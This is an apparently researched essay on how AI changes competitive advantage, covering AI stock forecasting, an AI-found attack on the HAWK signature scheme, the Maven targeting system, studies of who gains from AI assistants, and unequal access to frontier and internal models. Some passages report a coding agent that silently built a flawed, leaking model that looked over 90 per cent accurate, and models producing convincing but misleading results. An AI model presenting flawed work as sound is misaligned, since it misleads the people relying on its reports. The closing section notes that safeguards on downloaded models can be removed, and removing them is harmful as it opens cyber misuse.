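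Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that predicted share prices twelve months ahead from company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. Its forecasts were more accurate than professional analysts' forecasts for the same shares in 54.5 per cent of cases between 2001 and 2018, according to Maryland Smith's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), which covers the published version of the study.

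That small margin could have been worth a lot. Buying the shares the AI rated more highly than the analysts did, and selling short those it rated lower, would have earned 8 to 14 per cent a year beyond what standard measures of risk explain, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). These returns are hypothetical, however. Cao and colleagues also wrote in their 2022 draft that they kept improving the model until they were confident it could beat the analysts, so some of the margin may be luck, although they chose methods meant to reduce that risk.

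The analysts still did better than the AI on small companies, companies in financial distress, and those whose value lies in things like research rather than buildings. When Cao and colleagues added the analysts' forecasts to the model's data, the combined model beat the AI alone in about 56 per cent of cases in the draft. In the published version, it avoided about 90 per cent of the analysts' extreme errors and 40 per cent of the AI's, according to Maryland Smith. This is better than in the experiments where people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A likely reason is that a program combined the forecasts, so nobody had to judge when to overrule the AI.

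The analysts' forecasts also partly caught up with the AI's once satellite data, which the AI did not use, became available for the companies the analysts followed. The improvement came mainly from analysts whose brokerages had been hiring people with AI skills, so the new data alone were evidently not enough.

### Why a copied pattern stops paying

A trading pattern becomes less profitable as more people use it. Suppose a retailer's shares trade at $100, and its empty car parks mean that the price will fall to $97 when it reports its earnings. If only one fund knows this, it can sell short at $100 and make $3 a share. If several funds know, each tries to sell before the others, and their selling may push the price down to $97.50 before the report comes out. The last to sell makes 50 cents a share, which may not cover the cost of the data. If someone publishes the pattern and the data are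 free, the price should fall almost as soon as the car parks empty, leaving hardly any profit.

Prices can't fully reflect information that is expensive to find, because then nobody could earn back the cost of finding it. Katona and colleagues take this argument from the economists Grossman and Stiglitz, who made it in 1980. It implies that a pattern that requires costly data can keep earning traders roughly what the data cost, while a pattern that anyone can find by asking a cheap, widely available AI system should soon earn them almost nothing.

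Early users of new data can keep their advantage for several years. Katona and colleagues found that, on average, satellite coverage had no detectable effect on how early stock prices reflected a retailer's results, but prices gradually became more informative as more investors adopted such data. A competing supplier, Orbital Insight, began selling car-park data in mid-2015, more than four years after RS Metrics. Investors who bought from both suppliers could do better than those who bought from only one, which gave early users a way to stay ahead for longer.

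Slow disclosure helped them too. Other investors could have inferred from the short sales that somebody expected bad news, but the public saw short-selling figures only twice a month, and after a significant delay. By then the retailer might already have reported its results.

### What the HAWK attack was worth as a secret

Someone who secretly breaks a cryptographic scheme may be able to use the attack for longer than a trader can use a pattern, because forging a signature doesn't move a public price. But the secret is valuable only if people use the scheme, the attack is practical, and nobody else finds it. The attack on the signature scheme HAWK met all three of these conditions poorly.

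No live system used HAWK, and the attack was practical only against its smallest version, which the designers had published as a target for codebreakers. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's code could recover a key for that version in about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations, which is still far too many to be practical.

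Other people were close behind. HAWK hides its secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack much easier, and Claude Mythos Preview found one that worked. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. In his view, finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step. Leiden University reports that a person reached similar results later the same week.

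Anthropic already had the attack in June, at least four weeks before that person. Four weeks is a long time in a stock market but very little for a signature scheme still going through a standards process. The person may also have had an easier task if they already knew an attack existed.

A cryptography researcher wrote on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly, without fundamentally new mathematics. This kind of work suits an operator with many agents, because success depends on patiently trying things that few experts have had time to try. For the same reason, a rival with similar agents may soon find the same result.

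Publication ended whatever private advantage remained, because everyone who might have relied on HAWK now has the same warning. The designers withdrew HAWK, though they could have repaired it by doubling its parameters. The larger version would not have been competitive because HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

### Twenty people and a targeting system

Military organisations may find it harder to copy each other's advantages, because a rival needs sensors, weapons and trained staff as well as software. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System, a targeting program that collects satellite images and other sensor data, highlights possible targets for analysts, and passes each strike request up the chain of command and on to the unit that will fire. Without it, staff do much of this by hand.

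*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that a targeting staff of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting staff supported by more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider the 2003 targeting operation the most efficient of its kind in US military history.

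The hundredfold saving in staff doesn't account for the many people outside the headcount who worked on the system. At least 21 companies took part, in 90-day cycles of development and testing, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The corps also developed Maven largely through exercises, where it faced no enemy fire. Part of the gain came not from AI but from giving artillery staff direct access to satellite data and replacing manual paperwork with a digital process.

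Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, including any time spent checking whether the software had identified the target correctly.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States later used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. This is stronger evidence than an exercise because the system worked at scale in a real conflict. But an army can strike only as many targets as it has weapons for, so Maven alone doesn't explain the number of strikes. The count also doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones or how much the strikes helped to win the war.

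### False patterns, shared errors and rivals who adapt

Searching through more options produces more false discoveries as well as more real ones. Suppose agents test 1,000 possible trading patterns, of which only 10 are real. A test that detects 80 per cent of the real patterns and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others will pass 8 real patterns and about 50 false ones, so about 86 per cent of the patterns that pass will be false. Running more agents with the same test won't lower that proportion. The operator needs a stricter test, or new data that wasn't used in the search.

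Language models can also write convincing arguments for false results, and according to Cryptography Engineering, they are better at producing results that look real but mislead than at producing real ones. The HAWK attack was easy to check, but the attack on weakened AES needed too much computation to run in full. According to Anthropic, the model found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They weren't specialists in cryptography, so experts might have been quicker, but an operator who has to act within days may have to either use an unchecked discovery or go without it.

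Even when a pattern is real, its usefulness depends on the quality of the data. RS Metrics' satellites covered 58 per cent of the average retailer's shops, passed over most of the country only between late morning and early afternoon, and couldn't photograph car parks that were underground or hidden by cloud. Soldiers using Maven noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather changed. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the corps. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when their accuracy dropped, as Probasco reports, but only staff who can still do the work themselves have that option.

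Consulting more copies of an AI system doesn't necessarily help, because they may all make the same mistake. If 100 forecasters make independent errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical error to a tenth. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to about 71 per cent, and adding more forecasters barely helps. An operator with a hundred copies of one model may therefore have far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. When rivals all use that model, a shared mistake may not change their positions relative to each other, but they can all lose to someone who doesn't make it.

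Rivals also change their behaviour once they know what the other side can see. An army that expects satellites to look for its tanks can hide them or build decoys. Retailers responded too when investors began using satellite images to count the cars in their car parks. Liu, Qiu and colleagues found in *Big Data Availability and Asymmetric Voluntary Disclosures* that managers issued fewer forecasts of good news after this data went on sale, while forecasts of bad news did not change. Investors who couldn't afford the data therefore lost some of the public information they had relied on, while hedge funds gained a private source.

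## Whether the same tool narrows or widens the gap between users

If everyone has the same AI system, the gap between strong and weak users might shrink, because the AI supplies skills that weaker users lack. A poor writer, for example, gains more from an AI that writes well than a professional writer does. But the gap might also grow, because users still have to decide what to ask for and which answers to trust, and stronger users may be better at that.

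Whether the same tool narrows or widens the gap between users depends partly on how reliable the AI is. Suppose two shopkeepers each get ten suggestions from the same AI. A good suggestion earns $100 and a bad one loses $100. One shopkeeper follows all ten. The other has some judgement, and follows 80 per cent of the good suggestions and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If half the suggestions are good, the trusting shopkeeper breaks even and the choosy one makes $300 on average. If nine in ten are good, the trusting shopkeeper makes $800 and the choosy one makes $700 on average, because the choosy one turns down more good suggestions than bad ones.

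The two shopkeepers do equally well when 80 per cent of suggestions are good, which is also how often the choosy shopkeeper judges a suggestion correctly. Above that point, judgement does more harm than good. The point is higher when mistakes are more expensive. If a bad suggestion loses $1,000 instead of $100, the choosy shopkeeper stays ahead until about 98 per cent of suggestions are good.

### Where weaker users gained most

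The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers who got access to an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, they resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers resolved roughly 30 to 34 per cent more, according to a summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). The most experienced and skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

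*Verified, not generated* (2026) explains that the assistant had learned from the conversations of successful support workers, so it could pass their methods on to novices. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that it also helped individual workers more with the kinds of problem they rarely saw. The first draft of the study dates from April 2023, and the assistant used an early GPT model, so the results don't show what current systems can do. The study is still good evidence that AI can make up for a worker's lack of experience.

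A later experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found the same pattern, except that the top workers did worse with the tool. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer-service workers with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a random half of them had an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by an average of 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The effect is small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats.

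The assistant narrowed the gap between workers at Alibaba. Those with low ratings before the experiment improved the most, while those who had been in the top fifth got worse ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. When the top workers used the suggestions, they spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that already worked.

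Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the larger gaps between people with different amounts of education. In late 2025, they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, to answer an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. Participants had to diagnose the problem from a short report and propose a solution. A random half could use a GPT-4.1 assistant that already had the report.

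Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a degree or other post-school course scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less education. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) With AI, the gap was 0.139, about three quarters smaller. The more-educated group improved by 0.834 standard deviations and the less-educated group by 1.242. Less-educated people with AI scored much higher than more-educated people without it.

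The remaining gap was too small to distinguish reliably from chance, but the groups differed in how they used the assistant. More-educated participants gave it more detailed instructions. Less-educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste its text into their answer unchanged.

The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the problem they had just worked on. Among people who had used AI, the more-educated group was again ahead, by 0.200 standard deviations. Participants who had asked the AI for a lot of help did equally well on the original task whether they spent a long or a short time on it, but those who had spent longer did much better once the assistant was gone. They may have been more capable or interested to begin with, but it is also plausible that people learn little from an answer they merely pass on.

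### Where stronger users gained most

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser that used GPT-4. They found no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15 per cent better, though that second estimate is less certain.

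The difference came from which advice the entrepreneurs chose to follow. The weak performers don't seem to have asked worse questions or received worse advice. This closely resembles the example of the two shopkeepers, except that the weaker users in Kenya lost money on balance.

Anand and Idan's *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) looked more directly at skill in using AI. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, and asked them to study how language models work for at least three hours a day for three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 56 per cent on average and the others 48 per cent.

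Students who were better at prompting ChatGPT and at filtering and checking its answers gained significantly more from it, but students with better grades or more prior knowledge did not. Beginners with this skill gained the most, while beginners without it gained much less. A written guide to the topics, with a suggested order, seemed to help the less skilled beginners. It raised beginners' average score from 38 to 45 per cent and reduced the spread of scores by about a third, though the evidence for the higher average is weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

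Anand and Idan don't make clear exactly what skill they measured. They list it among the things students assessed in themselves, but later write that they inferred it from students' behaviour. The students were also learning about language models, which may be easier for someone who is good at using one. The result is suggestive, but I don't think this experiment establishes skill with AI as an ability separate from general ability and interest.

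Usage data point in the same direction. *Learning curves*, Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report, compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The headline finding was a 10 per cent higher success rate for the long-standing users. In the report's statistical analysis, the raw difference was about 5 percentage points. It fell to about 3 points when the analysis compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points after further controls such as country and choice of model.

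Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and nobody checked with the users. Anthropic acknowledges that people who got poor results may have given up on Claude within six months, leaving a more successful group behind, and that early adopters may be more technical. Practice probably helps, but a difference of 3 or 4 points doesn't suggest that long-standing users are far ahead.

### Why the studies disagree

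The support workers and the Argentine participants worked on questions someone else had set, with the relevant information at hand and AI suggestions that were usually good enough to use. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to decide which problems to work on and which advice suited their own business, and might not find out for months whether they had chosen well. *Verified, not generated* similarly concludes that AI narrowed gaps where it supplied expertise that users lacked or was reliably good at the task, and widened them or did harm where users had to decide how far to rely on it.

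Cruces and colleagues report that in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who had started in the lower half improved by about 43 per cent on tasks that the AI could do well, and those in the upper half by 17 per cent. On a task chosen to be beyond the AI, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

So once an AI becomes reliable enough at a task, it can narrow a gap between users that it used to widen. The same improvement may lead people to try harder tasks, where their judgement matters again. We have no reason to expect the effect on the gap to be the same for all work or from year to year.

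### Equal work and unequal results

Even when AI makes people's work more equal, their rewards may stay just as unequal. In the experiment in Argentina, Cruces and colleagues paid participants by their rank among people with the same education level and access to AI. The top third got 25,000 pesos, the middle third half that, and the bottom third nothing. AI greatly improved the answers of the less-educated participants, but a third of them still got nothing. The researchers chose this rule partly for fairness, but many real contests for jobs, contracts and votes also reward rank.

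In the contest function, a smaller difference in quality can matter as much as a larger one did if *r*, which measures how decisive a small advantage is, rises. Suppose one supplier's work has a quality of 10, a rival's has a quality of 8, and *r* is 5. The better supplier wins about 75 per cent of the contracts. If AI raises their quality to 20 and 19 and *r* stays at 5, the better supplier's share falls to 56 per cent, so the results become more equal along with the work.

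But AI may also prevent the careless mistakes that used to let the weaker supplier win now and then. With less luck, *r* goes up. If *r* reaches 20, the better supplier wins 74 per cent of the contracts, almost as many as before, although the two now do nearly identical work.

If AI lets every supplier write an excellent proposal, customers may instead choose the supplier with the best reputation or the most capital, and these may be less equally distributed than the ability to write proposals. But some people never got to compete because they couldn't write an acceptable proposal, and AI could greatly improve both their proposals and their chances of winning work.

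### When agents do the whole job

Most of these experiments used assistants that answered questions or suggested text. An AI agent that does a whole job leaves the user with less to do. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this makes users' finished work more equal, but that they still differ in how well they understand it.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), for example, novices using coding agents submitted code as accurate as that of experts, but understood it less well. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) found something similar among 20 professionals at a large technology company, all using the same agent, who had half an hour to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. Novices' work was 14.6 per cent more complete than experts', because experts spent more time exploring the data and questioning the agent.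 Experts scored somewhat higher for validity (59 against 50 per cent) and much higher for understanding what they had made (51 against 22 per cent).

The data did not record who had left, so someone had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent built this substitute from the same data it then used to make predictions. The resulting model appeared to be more than 90 per cent accurate, but it was only predicting something the agent had made up. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11, including four experts, had this flaw in their work and did not notice it. Only two participants in the whole study showed awareness of the problem, and both were experienced data scientists.

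With 20 people and a half-hour limit, the study can't establish how large these differences are in general. But it complicates the idea that stronger users benefit because they have better judgement. That judgement helps only with mistakes they can spot, and they may miss many mistakes in fluent, finished work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. Its strictest measure of success required hard evidence, such as software passing its tests. By that measure, among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded only slightly more often than everyone else, at 34 per cent compared with 29 per cent.

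Knowing the subject of the task mattered more. Users who appeared to be novices at the task succeeded in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert here if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping program has to enforce. The agent took about 12 actions on average for each instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

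AI seems to have narrowed the gap in coding skill, while a gap in expertise remained. Most of the benefit of expertise came from reaching an intermediate level, and deeper expertise added little. However, Claude rated both the user's expertise and the success of the session from the same transcript. One sign of a novice was that Claude corrected the user more than the user corrected Claude. A session that went wrong for some other reason might therefore have made the user look less expert than they were.

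Handing more of the work to an AI can also help people who would otherwise reject its good advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with help from an AI that was better at the games than people are. In different games, the AI could recommend a move, comment on the player's own plan, or play for the player. The AI was equally capable each time, but players seemed to gain most when it played for them, because they couldn't reject its good moves.

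Differences between users reappear when they write the agent's instructions themselves. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) asked participants to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so each pair of agents was dividing $4,000. All participants had the same goal and could test their instructions as often as they liked. The results were, if anything, more unequal than when people haggled themselves.

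The wording of the instructions explained about 63 per cent of the variation in results, while participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent. Using better models made little difference. Unlike answering the boss's email, this task lets an agent get a better price only at the other side's expense. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and think it could become a new source of inequality. This inequality might be short-lived if agents learn to ask the right questions or rewrite poor instructions.

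### Why averages miss the people at the top

None of these studies was designed to find out what AI does for the most capable or powerful people. They mostly followed new support workers, students and people completing online tasks for a few dollars. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* warns that average gains misstate the benefit to any particular user or team, and this must be especially true of very unusual users. If one adult in 100,000 could get far more from AI than everyone else, a random sample of 1,174 people would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one.

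The tests also have a maximum score, so they can't measure differences between answers good enough to reach it. In Argentina, about 21 per cent of the more-educated participants with AI scored between 9.75 and 10 out of 10, compared with 13 per cent of the less-educated. A person directing AI agents on their own project isn't limited by a maximum score.

The effect that helps weaker users can also help people at the top, because even a brilliant person is a novice at most things. The researcher behind the HAWK attack, for example, was working outside their speciality. If a working knowledge of a subject is enough to get most of the benefit, as Anthropic's coding data suggest, someone with a working knowledge of ten subjects can now do advanced work in all of them. A study of any one of those subjects would count this person as a weaker user catching up with the experts.

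People at the top can also use a small advantage many more times. Instructions that get an agent an extra $50 on each used car make only a minor difference in an experiment. But a dealer who can afford to run the agent in 10,000 negotiations makes an extra $500,000, while a person selling their own car makes an extra $50.

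## Who has access to the strongest systems

Most experiments on who gains from AI gave every user the same system. Outside those experiments, some people use much stronger models than others, and a rich user can run hundreds of copies of a model that a poorer user can afford for only a few hours a week. The strongest models are often available only to the company that trained them.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes unequal access to AI agents by availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all, which depends on whether a company offers it where they live, whether they can pay for it, and whether they know how to use it. Quality is how good each agent is, and quantity is how many agents the person can run.

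An agent's quality includes its speed, reliability and temperament, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect inequality to depend mostly on how well people's agents reason and which outside systems they can use. An agent that reasons well but can't connect to a bank or a company's database can only give advice. Banks, cloud companies and software platforms decide which agents may connect to their systems, so they influence how useful anyone's agents are.

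### What a large budget buys

In late 2026, anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model sold to the public, but people can afford very different amounts of it. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists subscriptions at $20, $100 and $200 a month. The $20 plan offers Fable only for an extra charge. The $100 plan includes it, but subscribers can use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it. The $200 plan doubles the weekly allowance.

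Businesses usually pay for AI based on how much they use. For *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Artificial Analysis ran the model at its highest setting on tasks from nine benchmarks. The average task cost $26.54 and took 44.1 minutes. At that rate, one agent working around the clock would cost about $870 a day, or $26,000 a month.

Anthropic states the limits of its $200 plan only as multiples of the $20 plan, so the amount of work it covers is harder to tell. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) estimates in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* that full use of a $200 plan provides about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) every 36 hours, worth about $125 at list prices. That would be $2,500 over a month. The table combines his estimate with the cost and time per task from Artificial Analysis. The two daily budgets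 are roughly what the median and 90th-percentile researchers at OpenAI used in August.

| Budget | Tasks a month | Agents working around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| $200 subscription, used to the full | about 94 | 0.1 |
| $600 a day | about 680 | 0.7 |
| $7,000 a day | about 7,900 | 8 |
| $1 million a month | about 37,700 | 38 |

The subscriber gets far more work per dollar, but the plan limits total use. An operator spending $1 million a month gets about 400 times as much work from the same model. Parekh's estimate of what subscribers get is rough, and probably too high for Fable because only part of the allowance can be used on it. Even if subscribers got three times as much as he estimates, the operator would still get more than 100 times as much work.

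That doesn't make the operator 400 times as effective. Somebody still has to check the work, and Sharp and colleagues note that very similar agents increasingly repeat each other. Extra agents help most when a problem is hard to solve but a program can check the answer. Suppose each task in the table is an independent attempt at such a problem. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the subscriber already has a 61 per cent chance of solving it within a month. If only one in 10,000 succeeds, the chance is 0.9 per cent for the subscriber and 98 per cent for the operator.

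AI companies already work on this scale. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), the company used on the order of 10,000 agents at once, which would cost about $360,000 an hour at Fable's price.

### Why directing agents differs from owning a better tool

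People have always had unequal tools, but Sharp and colleagues give two reasons to think that AI agents are different. First, a person can delegate to them on a large scale. A better spreadsheet makes an accountant more productive, but the accountant still has to put in the hours. Someone who directs many agents is more like an employer, whose staff keep working when the employer is away. Until recently, anyone who wanted a staff of a hundred had to recruit, pay and manage a hundred people.

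The second reason is that agents can compete directly with each other. A patient tenant might do well negotiating with a landlord in person. If both send agents, the tenant's patience no longer helps, and the result may depend on whose agent is better. Sharp and colleagues argue this mostly from how agents work, and acknowledge that researchers have hardly begun to measure the effects. In the experiment with the used Toyota, people's instructions mattered much more than which model they used.

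Agents could also make life more equal. Complicated forms burden people with low incomes more heavily, and an agent could fill in the forms and look for unclaimed benefits. Agents could compare prices for shoppers and spot misleading offers. With agents, a new company could do work that used to require a large staff, and a citizens' group could draft policy proposals and run a campaign. In most of these examples, the person is dealing with an organisation that already has a staff, so a first agent may help the person far more than another agent would help an organisation that already has many.

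A minimum level of access for everyone could do a lot of good even if some people have much more. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to AI agents good enough to be useful. A government could provide an agent itself or subsidise private ones, although people might have no alternative if the government were the only supplier. A guaranteed minimum would work well for claiming a benefit, because one person's claim can succeed without anyone else losing. It would help less in a lawsuit or an auction, where rivals can use more agents.

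### The models that companies keep to themselves

AI companies use new models themselves before releasing them, so even outsiders with large budgets can't buy the newest ones right away. The difference in capability between the models these companies use and those they offer to the public is called the internal-external gap.

Part of the delay before a company releases a model is due to ordinary work. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) points out that the company has to build safeguards and a user interface, make arrangements with its cloud partners, consult its lawyers, and train the model for jobs that its own researchers don't need, such as designing presentations. The company's staff can use the model in the meantime.

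AI companies seem to benefit a great deal from having their strongest models to themselves. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote on X on 5 September 2026 that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". This is a claim that OpenAI gained from being the only one to have Astra, as well as from the model being useful. He also said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI would ship some products at its autumn developer conference instead of in the middle of 2027. However, Sottiaux was promoting a product his company had just put on sale, and a revised schedule is a weak measure of productivity.

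The gap remained after Astra went on sale. Three days after Sottiaux's post, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution and credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable" than Astra. Liberty notes that when competitors get access to one generation, the company that made it may already be using the next. Even large technology companies can be in this position. Meta builds its own models but reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

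If AI progress speeds up, the same delay in releasing models leaves the public further behind. Suppose a company keeps each new model to itself for three months, and its best model improves by 10 points a month on some test. The public's model is then 30 points behind. If AI research accelerates and the best model improves by 30 points a month, the same three-month delay leaves the public's model 90 points behind.

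Patel expects the delay to grow as well. Preparing a release takes staff time away from the next model, and that loss will seem greater as research speeds up. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, while internal work attracts less attention. And income from customers may look small compared with the gains from building superintelligence first.

A leaked investor letter offers one sign that companies are moving this way. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites the letter. The letter estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70 per cent of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. However, these are an investment firm's estimates, and Anthropic can't easily stop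 selling its best products when it spends this much on computing and its need for customers' money is growing rapidly.

Nobody outside the AI companies has measured the gap between their unreleased and public models. The best account of it is *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026). More than two dozen sources described debates inside the companies and said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The article reports that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. It also reports that people at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and that some think the companies should stop training new ones.

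The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" could mean many things, but some of the unreleased models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used one model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and another model helped OpenAI prove hundreds of mathematical results.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied in its response that there is a gap. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

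Mills also describes a compromise that some people favour, in which companies keep the strongest models to themselves and outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. A hospital, for example, might get a new drug without directing the model used to find it. The public could become much healthier and richer, but the companies would decide which problems the strongest models work on.

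### What spreads access

Companies hold back their newest models, but older capabilities quickly become cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

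The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is first reached, by 66 per cent a quarter, and by about 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors reach it. This means people who pay for early access are partly paying for an advantage over those who don't have it yet. They also caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in real use.

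The newest models remain expensive. Anthropic charged 20 per cent less for Fable 5.2 than for the previous version (Franzen, 2026: *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.2 still cost more per task than any of the other 72 models in Artificial Analysis' comparison.

Lower prices also help the operator with $1 million a month. If prices fall 13-fold in a year and subscriptions become more generous to match, the subscriber can run about 1,200 tasks a month and the operator about 490,000, so the operator still gets 400 times as much. But the subscriber becomes much more likely to solve some hard problems. Where one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the subscriber's chance of solving the problem within a month rises from 0.9 per cent to about 12 per cent after one year of falling prices, and to about 80 per cent after two. This helps a patient who needs a treatment, but not a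 company that must find the treatment before a better-funded rival does in order to patent it.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, also spread access. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when released, so the delay hasn't obviously grown. But if progress is faster now, the same delay means a larger difference in capability, as with the internal-external gap.

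Raschka compares open-weight models only with publicly available ones, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Kimi is therefore at least 93 days behind the frontier, but the full gap is unknown.

Models a few months behind the strongest are good enough for a lot of work. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models such as Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Users don't need their own data centre, because hosting companies run open models for a fee. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March. Money still matters, because someone who runs 1,000 copies of a free model has to pay for the computing each one uses.

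Cloutier and colleagues also describe AI companies competing for customers by resetting their usage limits early. This competition gives the public better models for less money, but it doesn't force a company to release its best one. A company only has to match what its rivals offer to keep its customers. If every leading company holds back its strongest model, customers can't get anything better by switching.

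### Who should get a dangerous ability first

A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful to the hospital and to a blackmailer. Scientific American reported that Anthropic declined to release its model Mythos to the public earlier in 2026 because it was too good at finding such flaws. The company has since found a way to sell most of the model's capabilities. Vonk (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to customers who go through a verification programme.

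Both versions cost the same, so a rich applicant whom Anthropic turns down can't get Mythos by offering more money. Access depends on whether the company trusts the applicant. Approval also affects the quality of the AI help people get, because a security researcher without it has a model that refuses part of the job.

Giving defenders early access to a model that can find security flaws can make almost everyone safer, including people who never use it. Anthropic showed HAWK's designers the attack on their signature scheme weeks before publishing it, and a software company can likewise fix a flaw before criminals learn to find it. But this head start may last only a few months if open-weight models catch up in cybersecurity about as fast as they do on general tests. After that, anyone could download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies.

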